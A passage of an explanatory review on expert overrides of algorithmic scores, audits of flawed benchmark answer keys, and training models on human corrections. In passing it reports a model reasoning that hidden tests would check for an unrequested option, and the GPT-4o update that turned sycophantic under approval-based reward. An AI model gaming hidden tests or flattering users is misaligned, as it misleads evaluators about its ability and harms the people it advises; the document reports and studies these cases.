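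This is good evidence that experts can compensate for a fault, but it doesn't show that they outperform software that works. The researchers mostly compared workers' decisions with the corrected score, which is only what the same software would have predicted from the right inputs. The decision to open a case is closer to an independent outcome, but another professional makes that decision, and only for families that somebody chose to investigate.

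The workers also had advantages that many experts lack. They heard the call, they could look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned the job before the software was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who have always worked with a score would do as well.

### When overrides make things worse

Some overrides are reactions to noise. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges didn't change theirs. Fildes and colleagues cite similar behavior in forecasting experiments, where people saw patterns in random ups and downs and adjusted forecasts to fit them. In one experiment, people kept doing this even while a display showed that the adjustments were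 costing them money.

Optimism probably explains much of the trouble with upward forecasts. The people who agreed on the final number included marketing and sales staff, who may have expected too much of their own promotions. Office politics can also push forecasts up or down. In an earlier study of a multinational company, 92% of forecasters thought politics influenced their forecasts.

Outside pressure can also make experts accept recommendations they would normally override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A system trained on decisions from those months would treat the judges' compliance as agreement, when they may only have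 wanted to avoid blame.

The override rate also depends partly on how the software presents its advice. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding a bail recommendation changed Kentucky judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. A developer therefore can't treat the override rate as a simple measure of how often experts think the system is wrong.

### Older systems and newer ones

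All four systems are old and simple by current standards. The forecasts date from 2003 to 2005, the hiring tests are at least a decade old, and the two risk scores came into use in 2016. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several more recent court studies that also report frequent overrides. It reports that some bail judges outperformed the software. These judges may be better at identifying which extra information matters, but the review calls the evidence for this only suggestive because the sample was 62 judges.

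A more capable system may leave experts less to add. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the points system with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, misconduct fell by another 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the software rose from 90% to 95%. Similarly, in the experiment with Google's g-AMIE, physicians' edits worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved. A language model that reads the whole file might also account for the mental illness that a points system leaves out. But it would still lack what the expert saw in the room, and its mistakes might be harder to recognize than an input wrongly set to zero.

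### Learning from overrides

Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of automated drug alerts, depending on the study, and most hospitals treat these overrides as a problem to reduce. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides instead, while estimating how well each clinician can judge each kind of recommendation.

In their main example, software recommends that primary care clinicians start heart-failure patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes hospitalization less likely. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and agrees. A recently trained nurse practitioner knows that guidelines favour the drug but has never started anyone on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts the recommendation because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. Only the experienced doctor's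 response gives much evidence about whether the recommendation was good.

If 35 of 50 clinicians lack the confidence to follow a drug recommendation and refer their patients instead, a system that learns from the raw overrides will count the referrals as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. It can remove advice that is correct but hard to carry out, which is where less experienced clinicians most need help. To avoid this bias, Singh and colleagues separate five reasons for an override.

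| Reason for the override | What the developer should update |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The information the system receives |
| The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The reward model |
| There's no time or staff to do it now | Nothing |
| A clinic rule requires something else | The system's record of local rules |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence | The estimate of that clinician's capability |

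The first row matters because a model that copies such an override without having the missing fact can only guess at the reason, as with ungrounded edits to text. Clinicians rarely state their reasons, so the system has to infer them from patterns in the data, but behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what someone wanted.

The mathematics extends the Bradley–Terry model. If r is the recommendation and a′ is what the clinician did instead, the probability that she prefers a′ is

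σ( β(κ) · [ R(a′) − R(r) ] ), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here R is the reward, which also depends on the patient's condition and the clinic's payment contract. κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1, and the developer sets β₀ and β₁. A more capable clinician has a higher β, so the system treats her choices as stronger evidence. The training objective also multiplies each response by β, so at the start of training a clinician's influence on the reward is proportional to β².

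Suppose the 15 clinicians who prescribe the drug have a capability of 0.9 and the 35 who refer have 0.2. With β₀ at 0.1 and β₁ at 1, the prescribers' combined influence is 15 × 1.0² = 15 and the others' is 35 × 0.3² ≈ 3, so the system keeps recommending the drug. With β₀ at 2, the totals are 126 for the prescribers and 169 for the others, so the system suppresses the recommendation. Singh and colleagues describe the framework as robust to suppression bias by construction, but that holds only if the developer chooses suitable weights and the capability estimates are right.

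Estimating a clinician's capability is harder. The system bases its estimate on how well its current reward model predicts her choices, uses the new estimates to update the reward model, and repeats. If it starts by learning what most clinicians do, the 15 who prescribe the drug will look incapable. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and suggest starting from credentials, specialty and years of experience, then rejecting any finished model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. Experience may be a poor starting point. Among the bail judges, neither years on the job nor a law degree predicted who would beat the software, although medicine could be different.

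Comparing overrides with outcomes brings back the selective labels problem. Patients whom clinicians refer to a cardiologist may be sicker to begin with, so a bad result doesn't prove that the referral was wrong. Singh and colleagues say that developers will need statistical methods to separate cause from coincidence, but they don't develop any. They also warn that a system can create new gaps in its own data. Once it stops recommending a treatment, clinicians no longer accept or reject that advice, so the log won't show if dropping it was a mistake. They suggest bringing back some abandoned recommendations from time to time and auditing the system against guidelines. Weighting overrides by clinicians' capability doesn't help if the best clinicians share a bias, because the system will then learn that bias faster.

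Singh and colleagues propose a framework but report no test of it. They developed it from their work on a live system and say that validation is under way. Figures such as a 15% override rate among experienced doctors and 80% among new nurse practitioners are illustrations rather than measurements.

### Whether the outcome is the right standard

An expert can do badly on the measured outcome because she was pursuing a different goal. This is least likely with the bail judges, since the law there lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges might care more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the software. But an arrest isn't proof of a crime, so even this outcome depends partly on where the police look.

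Judges may weigh several aims when they sentence people. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Young people reoffend more often, but a judge may think that youth makes someone less to blame. If she gives a 19-year-old a short sentence and he reoffends, her override was wrong as a prediction, but the sentence may still have been right. Other overrides are harder to defend by any standard. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

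The hiring study measured how long workers stayed, which mattered to the firms because turnover was expensive and the median worker left after 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that managers were choosing faster workers who left sooner, which could have been a reasonable preference.

In Allegheny County, the software predicted whether officials would remove a child from home and whether anyone would call the hotline about the child again. Both are signs of harm, but they also depend on what officials and neighbours choose to do. The county never expected workers to follow the score every time, because a family's predicted risk is only one reason to investigate.

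Singh and colleagues judge overrides by a reward that depends on how the clinic gets paid. They favour contracts that pay when a patient reaches a target, such as a certain blood pressure, within the year. This would usually serve the patient. But suppose a doctor reduces the medication of a frail 88-year-old woman because she keeps getting dizzy and falling. She then misses her target, and the system records the doctor's override as a failure.

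## Audits of expert-written answer keys

An expert who writes an answer key corrects outputs before they exist and may never see them. If a doctor correcting an AI's summary puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung, only that summary is wrong, but a wrong answer in a key lowers the score of every system that answers the question correctly. Developers also use keys, like rubrics, to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, so an error in a key can change the model as well as its score.

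Answer keys are at least easier to check than a log of edits, because they stay the same and anyone who has one can recheck it. Since 2025, auditors have rechecked the keys to several well-known *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models.

### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from the history of open-source software. The model reads a report of a problem and the code as it was before the problem was fixed, then writes its own fix. The answer key is a set of tests that the model never sees, and its fix must pass all of them. OpenAI put the collection together in 2024, after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

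OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, prompted by slow progress at the top of the rankings. It covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests demanded specific code details that the task didn't require. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

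The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set, and the true share is probably higher because nobody audited the other 362. Auditing only hard tasks would miss most tests that are too lax, since a model rarely fails those.

Three engineers had already approved each of these tasks, so the faults are probably hard to see from the key alone. A reviewer who reads a test beside the original fix will find that they match. To notice the fault, the reviewer has to imagine a different working fix that the test would reject.

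OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and their reviews produced a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The other 445 tasks didn't get the deeper review.

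### Questions in mathematics and science

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but it waited for people to check them before publishing new scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch keeps all but twelve problems private, so outsiders can't judge most of the corrections.

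Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many academic fields. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who built it, report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they limited review to five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers didn't have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse, which makes AI tools for searching scientific literature, later used its own AI agent and independent experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation.

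Phan and colleagues replied with their own checks. Their experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure was 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. These numbers aren't directly comparable with FutureHouse's, because an expert may have good reason to side with the key against a published paper, or may share the key writer's mistake.

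In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, several leading models attempted the question repeatedly, and a second group of experts decided whether to approve it. They approved 668 questions unchanged. Where a question looked repairable, two other expert teams separately proposed corrections, and the deciding group chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The paper classifies the remaining 689 as uncertain.

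This doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong, because some revisions may have changed only the explanation, and the uncertain group includes questions from fields where correctness is hard to establish. Model scores give a rougher but more useful estimate of the share of faulty questions. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was faulty. If their scores on the other questions barely changed, faulty questions made up between about a sixth and a third of those compared, which is much closer to what the other audits found.

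### Four kinds of fault

The most obvious fault is a *wrong answer*. Suppose the doctors who wrongly believe that patients should stop a certain drug before surgery write the key to a medical exam. Every model that gives the current advice will lose the mark. (This case is invented.)

Sometimes an answer key would be fine if the question were complete. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The original programmers fixed three separate problems in this function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one, a missing root at zero. Models often added the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two problems. OpenAI first classed this as a fault in the tests and later as a fault in the description. Either label is reasonable, since rewriting the tests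 to match the description, or the description to match the tests, would solve the problem.

A test can be stricter than the task description. One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of a program, so that the diagrams show what type of value each variable should hold. The tests try to import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmers wrote but the description doesn't mention. A model can produce correct diagrams without this function and still fail, because the tests crash before they examine any diagram.

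Finally, a *test can be too lax*, which is easy to overlook because people rarely investigate a passing result. In τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, even an empty response could count as a success. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed most on this kind of fault. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' figure was 4.1%.

OpenAI points out that programmers write such tests to validate one change, not to define what any good solution must do. Like the doctor's edits, the tests were useful for ordinary work before a developer treated them as a measurement.

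### Disagreement with the key

Most of these audits used models to choose which questions people should check. This works because a strong model's answer is more likely to differ from the key when the key is wrong, so the questions it fails include a disproportionate share of the faulty ones.

The same effect can leave a new benchmark with many wrong answers in its key. Phan and colleagues kept a question only if leading models' answers didn't match the key. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate questions, 50 have wrong answers in the key. Models get 80% of the sound questions right and never match a wrong answer. The filter then removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. If models got 95% of the sound questions right, about half the remaining questions would be bad. Careful review after the filtering could remove them,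 but five minutes is very little time to review a question that experts designed to be difficult.

When several models disagree with an answer key, the key may still be right. Models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes, and a good hard question often has a tempting wrong answer. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong keys. Several models agree on a different answer for 60 of those 100, but they also do so for 90 of the 900 questions with right keys. Of the 150 questions flagged this way, only 40% have wrong keys. That is well above the 10% the auditor would find by checking questions at random, but adopting the models' answers would introduce 90 errors while fixing 60. The other 40 wrong keys would remain, perhaps because the models disagreed among themselves or made the same mistake as the key.

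In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers confirmed the flags on 87% of the 286 flagged tasks, and agents confirmed 70%. Both groups had more to go on than differing opinions, because they could examine the original fix and the tests. An auditor of a chemistry question may have to go back to the literature or redo the calculation.

Using models in an audit also makes the new scores harder to interpret. Zhai and colleagues treat the rise in scores, and a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the original questions, as evidence that their revisions were sound. But models' answers had helped identify the faults and suggest repairs, so scores would also rise if the experts sometimes deferred to a convincing wrong answer. The experts had the final say, which limits this problem, but people reviewing AI drafts have it too and still miss errors.

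Some mathematics problems can be graded without a reference answer. Epoch AI has assembled 68 problems for which a model must write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The computer can accept any valid proof, including one no expert had thought of. Someone still has to translate the original problem into Lean correctly. AI systems translated 18 of the problems, and Epoch acknowledges that errors may remain in the translations.

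### What a perfect solver scores

Suppose a key rejects correct answers on a share *e* of the questions. If a model solves a share *a* of the sound questions, and gets credit on a share *m* of the faulty ones anyway, its score is

(1 − e) · a + e · m

A perfect solver that doesn't know the key's mistakes has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. The figures below apply this formula to the audits. For SWE-Bench Pro, they exclude tasks whose main fault was lax tests, since a correct solution passes those.

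| Benchmark | Share with a fault that could reject a correct answer | Perfect solver's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16.4% | At most 83.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23% to 25% | 75% to 77% |
| FrontierMath before the update | Up to 42% | 58% or more |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | About 30% | About 70% |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so by this reckoning the benchmark had little left to measure. Before its update, FrontierMath could also have greatly understated models' ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers of the corrected version. That score would have been impossible on the old version if every error had caused the key to reject the right answer.

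On SWE-Bench Pro, however, the best model scored 80.3%, higher than the perfect solver's score in the table, so some "broken" tasks must be passable. A model may pass them by guessing the name that a test expects, inferring an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or reproducing the original fix from its training data.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows direct evidence of memorization on the older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found that the model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new option, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced that option, and its stated reason for adding it was that hidden tests would check for new behavior.

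Knowing a key's wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a key is wrong on 20% of the questions, so correct answers to them are rejected. Model A solves 90% of the sound questions and gets no credit on the faulty ones, for a score of 72%. Model B solves 80% of the sound questions but has seen the key's answers to half of the faulty ones and repeats them, so it scores 64% + 10% = 74%. On FrontierMath, the ranking stayed similar after the corrections even though all the scores rose, so the errors there seem to have affected the models about equally.

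A faulty key can do more harm as a source of rewards. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for matching the key and 0 for anything else. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push on each possible answer is

p · (r − r̄)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer, *r* is the answer's reward and *r̄* is the model's average reward on the question. A positive push makes the answer more probable. Take a question with a wrong answer in the key. The model gives the right answer 90% of the time, the key's answer 2% of the time, and something else in the remaining cases. Its average reward is 0.02. The push on the key's answer is 0.02 × 0.98, or +0.020, and the push on the right answer is 0.9 × (−0.02), or −0.018. Training moves the model away from an answer it already had right.

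Early on, the push from sound questions easily outweighs the push towards the key's wrong answers. A right answer that the model gives 90% of the time on a sound question gets a push of +0.09. When the model reaches 99% on that question, the push falls to about +0.01, half as strong as the one towards the wrong answer. As the model improves, the key's mistakes make up a larger share of what it has left to learn. If the model never gives the wrong answer listed in the key, every attempt at that question earns zero and the model learns nothing from it.

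If a test is so strict that only code with a function called `get_annotation` earns a reward, training favors models that guess or remember what the original programmers did, which doesn't help a user whose software has no hidden tests. Lax tests can give half of a repair the same reward as a whole one, so training doesn't push the model to learn the other half.

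## What models learn when trained on corrections

Training on corrections usually makes a model better by the standard its correctors apply, so a reported improvement means little until we know who judged it. If doctors who hold an outdated belief both edit a model's drafts and rate the retrained model, their ratings will rise as the model learns to repeat their mistake. Many training experiments include no evidence from outside the group that supplied the corrections.

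### Translations that outscored their editors

Developers used to treat post-edits as new reference translations and discard the drafts. Berger and colleagues kept both because training a model to imitate a post-edit also makes the faulty draft more probable, since the two share most of their words.

A model favors the post-edit over the unedited version if it gives the post-edit a higher average probability per token. On German test sentences, the untrained model favored the post-edit 58% of the time, and imitation raised this only to 62%. Preference training raised it to 68%, and imitation followed by preference training raised it to 70%. In Russian, the share fell from 59% to 57% after imitation, a difference within the margin of error.

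The effect on translation quality is less certain. On an automatic measure with a maximum of 100, the German drafts scored 94.5 and the translators' post-edits 97.0. A model that imitated the post-edits also scored 97.0, and the best combination of imitation and preference training scored 97.6, higher than the post-edits it had learned from. That model may have translated better than the translators, since training on thousands of post-edits can average out individual slips. It may also have learned to write text that scores well on the measure, especially since the researchers used a smaller version of the same scoring program to decide when to stop training. A separate program ranked the methods in much the same order, but no translator judged the results. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, a related program's scores barely reflected improvements that human annotators found large,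 so a difference of half a point is hard to interpret.

Later work has made the basic assumption look weaker. A translator who edits a draft prefers her version to that draft, but might not prefer it to a newer model's translation. If newer models usually beat old post-edits, as Dhaipule and colleagues report, imitating those post-edits could make a newer model worse, even if every edit improved the original draft. The tests with simulated editors also showed that preference training on its own was unreliable.

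### A reward for good prose

Developers can't check the quality of a short story against a record, so they have to rely on readers to improve a model's prose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that creative writers had edited. Each paragraph came with quality scores from 1 to 10 for the original and edited versions. The best reward model learned both to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict the scores.

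The researchers tested it on five collections of judgments about which of two texts was better written, where guessing would be right half the time. They also tested a commercial program that only detects AI-written text.

| What the judges compared | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written and human-written passages | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Long stories, some by people and some by AI | 80.6% | 72.6% |
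| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two human-written passages | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Two AI answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The average of 74% overstates how good the reward model is. In the first collection, the detector gets a perfect score just by telling human writing from AI writing, without assessing quality. The third and fourth rows are better evidence because the reward model clearly beat the detector there.

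The reward model did no better than guessing at predicting the public's votes. Trained writers and ordinary readers may want different things from a text, and the model may have learned only what trained writers want. But the votes may also be noisy or depend more on content than style, since none of the systems tested matched them even 60% of the time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to improve new text. They trained language models to imitate the writers' whole process of finding a weak phrase, rewriting it and putting the new version in place. These models produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the researchers discarded any version that the reward model scored below its draft. For each draft, three writers from a group of nine professionals ranked the unedited text, a random remaining version and the version with the highest reward. The highest-reward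 version had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the unedited draft. Imitating the edits therefore helped a little, and using the reward model to choose among the results helped much more.

Writers were also more likely to prefer the higher-scoring of two texts when the gap in reward was larger. An individual writer preferred it only 55% of the time when the scores differed by at most half a point, but about 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

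The texts and judgments were new, so the result reflects more than memorization of the original edits. But the nine writers came from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, and the people who edited the training paragraphs had similar training. For a magazine that publishes such writers, their approval is close to the intended standard. A company writing product descriptions would want to ask its customers, even though the writers also preferred the high-reward versions of the experiment's marketing text.

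Edits also provide little information about writing much better than the editors' own. To score passages by award-winning authors, the researchers had to add 100 paragraphs by five such authors to the training data and give each a score of 10. The retrained reward model then scored award-winning writing above every language model's. This result partly reflects the scores the researchers assigned, although the test included authors the model hadn't seen.

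### Complaints in chat

Users constantly correct chatbots without filling in a feedback form. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that he asked for only one word.

The paper's method uses the complaint to find the fault in the original answer. The model calculates the probability of each token of that answer twice, once given only the question and once given the question and the complaint. The training signal for a token is

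ln( probability with the complaint / probability without it )

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 before the complaint and 0.95 after it. The signal is +0.05, so training barely changes the probability of that word. If the comma that begins the unwanted explanation falls from 0.60 to 0.03, its signal is −3.0, and training makes it much less likely. A thumbs-down, by contrast, would apply to the whole answer, including the part that was right.

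The calculation is only as good as the complaint and the model's response to it. Suppose a patient asks about his dose, the model correctly answers 25 mg from the chart, and he insists that it's 50 mg. If the model tends to defer to users, "25" becomes less probable after his complaint, and training pushes the model away from the right answer. A complaint about format is safer to learn from, because the user decides what format he wants.

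Such messages are common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two large public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of those late in longer conversations contained feedback. But longer conversations are a skewed sample, since users who got what they wanted have less reason to write again. Positive feedback was also associated with poor-quality prompts, so the researchers focused on training with negative feedback. Their results were mixed, and they describe the feedback as a noisy signal for learning.

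### Approval as the target

Making users' approval part of the reward can make a model sycophantic. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained this way, and three days later it began to withdraw it. In May, the company wrote that the update had made the model noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

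The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed out that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believed the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, so the buttons were probably only part of the cause.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trials couldn't have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training a model to win its evaluators' approval can raise their approval without making its answers more correct.

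This feedback came from ordinary users pressing a button, and experts may be harder to flatter. But if a busy doctor rates a fluent, confident summary without opening the chart, her rating also reflects how the summary seems to her.

### Sorting edits by what the model could have known

Researchers can test approval and accuracy separately with medical summaries, because they can compare each summary with both what a clinician wrote and the patient's notes. Jeong and colleagues did this after sorting clinicians' edits along three axes.

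- **Clinical or non-clinical:** whether the edit changes medical content, or only format and style.
- **Grounded or ungrounded:** whether the notes that the model received support a clinical edit.
- **Global or personal:** whether most clinicians would make the edit, or only some.

In the invented discharge summary, the corrected dose is a clinical, grounded and global edit. The potassium result phoned in by the laboratory is clinical but ungrounded. Putting the medications in a bulleted list is non-clinical and probably personal. The edit that names the wrong lung is also ungrounded, because it contradicts the notes. A developer who removes ungrounded edits would therefore remove this mistake along with the correct potassium result.

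The estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit is based on a scribe's drafts of one part of the note, the doctor's assessment and plan. A language model flagged 57% of 30,000 encounters. One author then reviewed 20 encounters and judged the flag correct in 80% of them, which gives an estimate of 45.6% (57% × 80%). Because only 20 were checked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 54%. The calculation also leaves out any notes with ungrounded edits that the model did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

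Outsiders can't repeat the estimate because the encounters are proprietary. Most of the authors list an affiliation with Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, and the two lead authors did the work as interns there. Abridge benefits if its customers' edits turn out to be valuable training data. The warning about raw edits doesn't obviously serve that interest, but the success of the remedy does, so it would be good for another group to test the remedy.

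### A simulated clinician

Jeong and colleagues built a set of simulated edits from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, so that they would have data they could release. For 5,821 hospital stays, they had three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) use the earlier notes to draft the section of the discharge summary that describes what happened in hospital.

GPT-5.5 then simulated a clinician's edits in two steps. It first changed the draft's medical content to match the summary a real clinician had written for the same stay, correcting errors, adding missing information and cutting redundant material. It then changed the style to match, for instance by writing "y.o." for "year old". Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the resulting edits and found all of them coherent and professionally written.

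The simulated clinician, however, edits much more heavily than the physicians at Davis did. It expanded Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, while the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a note. It also doesn't get tired or leave bad drafts unread, and every detail it adds comes from a real summary, so the data should contain few slips like naming the wrong lung. The experiment can therefore show what happens when a model learns from details that weren't available to it, but it provides much less evidence about ordinary mistakes or lightly edited notes.

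GPT-5.5 also labelled each edit along the three axes, and Jeong and colleagues compared its labels with those of nurse practitioners or other clinicians.

| Axis | Experts agreed unanimously | Automatic label matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 84% | 75% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 63% to 65% | 75% to 80% |
| Global or personal | 64% | 52% |

The 52% comes from 25 edits that GPT-5.5 had labelled global or personal in almost equal numbers, so random guessing would have done about as well. The researchers deliberately included rare combinations, such as global edits to style, and the labels may be better on typical edits. But the experts often disagreed with each other, so it isn't clear how much better any labelling could be.

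The groundedness labels are more useful, but not as good as they look. GPT-5.5 labeled about two thirds of the clinical edits to Llama's drafts as grounded. If that share is roughly right, a program that always answered "grounded" would match the experts about two thirds of the time.

### Raw and filtered edits

Jeong and colleagues trained each model to imitate the edited summaries, then tested it on other patients. One measure, MEDCON, compares the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another rates how accurately the summary reflects the earlier notes, on a scale from 1 to 5.

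| Model | Similarity before training | Similarity after | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

After training, all three models wrote summaries that were more like a clinician's but less faithful to the record. Their accuracy ended up similar, although Qwen had started a full point ahead of Gemma. The edited summaries they imitated contained many details that the notes didn't support, and the models learned to add such details.

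Some of the rise in similarity was to be expected, because the simulated clinician had copied real clinicians' summaries and the test compared the models' summaries with others written by real clinicians. The researchers had removed unsupported claims from these reference summaries so that models wouldn't get credit for inventing the same claims, but this didn't penalize models for inventing other claims. A developer who looked only at similarity would have concluded that the training worked.

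Training the models on the clinicians' original summaries, which were written without an AI draft, also raised similarity and lowered faithfulness, so editing wasn't the cause of the problem. Clinicians write down what they know, and some of it isn't in the notes. MIMIC-III may also lack notes that the clinicians could read at the time, which would exaggerate how much they added from elsewhere. The effect on training is the same in both cases, because the model's input lacks the information.

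To fix this, the researchers undid the ungrounded edits before training. They removed details the clinician had added without support from the notes, and restored the draft's wording where she had made unsupported replacements or deletions. For Qwen, they also tried removing only a random subset of the ungrounded edits from the training data.

| Ungrounded edits removed | Similarity to clinicians | Accuracy to the notes | Claims that the notes support |
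|---|---|---|---|
| (no training) | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90% |
| None | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.382 | 2.21 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.372 | 2.40 | 81% |
| 75% | 0.376 | 2.72 | 83% |
| All that GPT-5.5 flagged | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88% |

Filtering restored nearly all of Qwen's lost accuracy and kept 93% of its gain in similarity. So the model could learn to write more like a clinician almost entirely from edits that the notes supported, and the unsupported edits had added little except made-up details.

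Jeong and colleagues rightly take the steady improvement down the table as a sign that an imperfect filter is still worth using. But the last quarter of the ungrounded edits mattered a great deal, since removing the other 75% recovered only 57% of the accuracy that the full filter did. Label quality also matters. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5 to label and remove the edits, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

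Removing edits labelled personal too improved the faithfulness of Qwen and Llama a little further, but reduced their gains in similarity. The labels were so unreliable that this second filter probably discarded many edits that most clinicians would have made.

A hospital that filters its logs should keep the edits it removes, because they can show what information the model lacks. If doctors keep adding potassium results by hand, the model probably needs access to the laboratory system. The filter can also let bad medical advice through, because it checks edits against the notes. If earlier notes by the same team repeat the outdated advice about stopping a drug before surgery, an edit that adds that advice will pass.

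### When accuracy improved

The scores above come from automated comparisons, so Jeong and colleagues also asked nurse practitioners to compare summaries from the trained and untrained models against the notes for ten hospital stays. Three of them judged each pair without knowing which model had written which summary.

| Training data | Better grounded than the untrained model | About the same | Worse |
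|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits removed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten stays are too few to choose between the two filters, but the damage from raw edits is clear. In most cases, filtering prevented harm to faithfulness but did not improve it. The exception was Gemma, whose accuracy rose from 2.32 to 3.16 with GPT-5.5's filter and to 2.68 with Claude's. These results are better evidence than a rise in similarity because the edits came from neither the nurse practitioners nor the notes.

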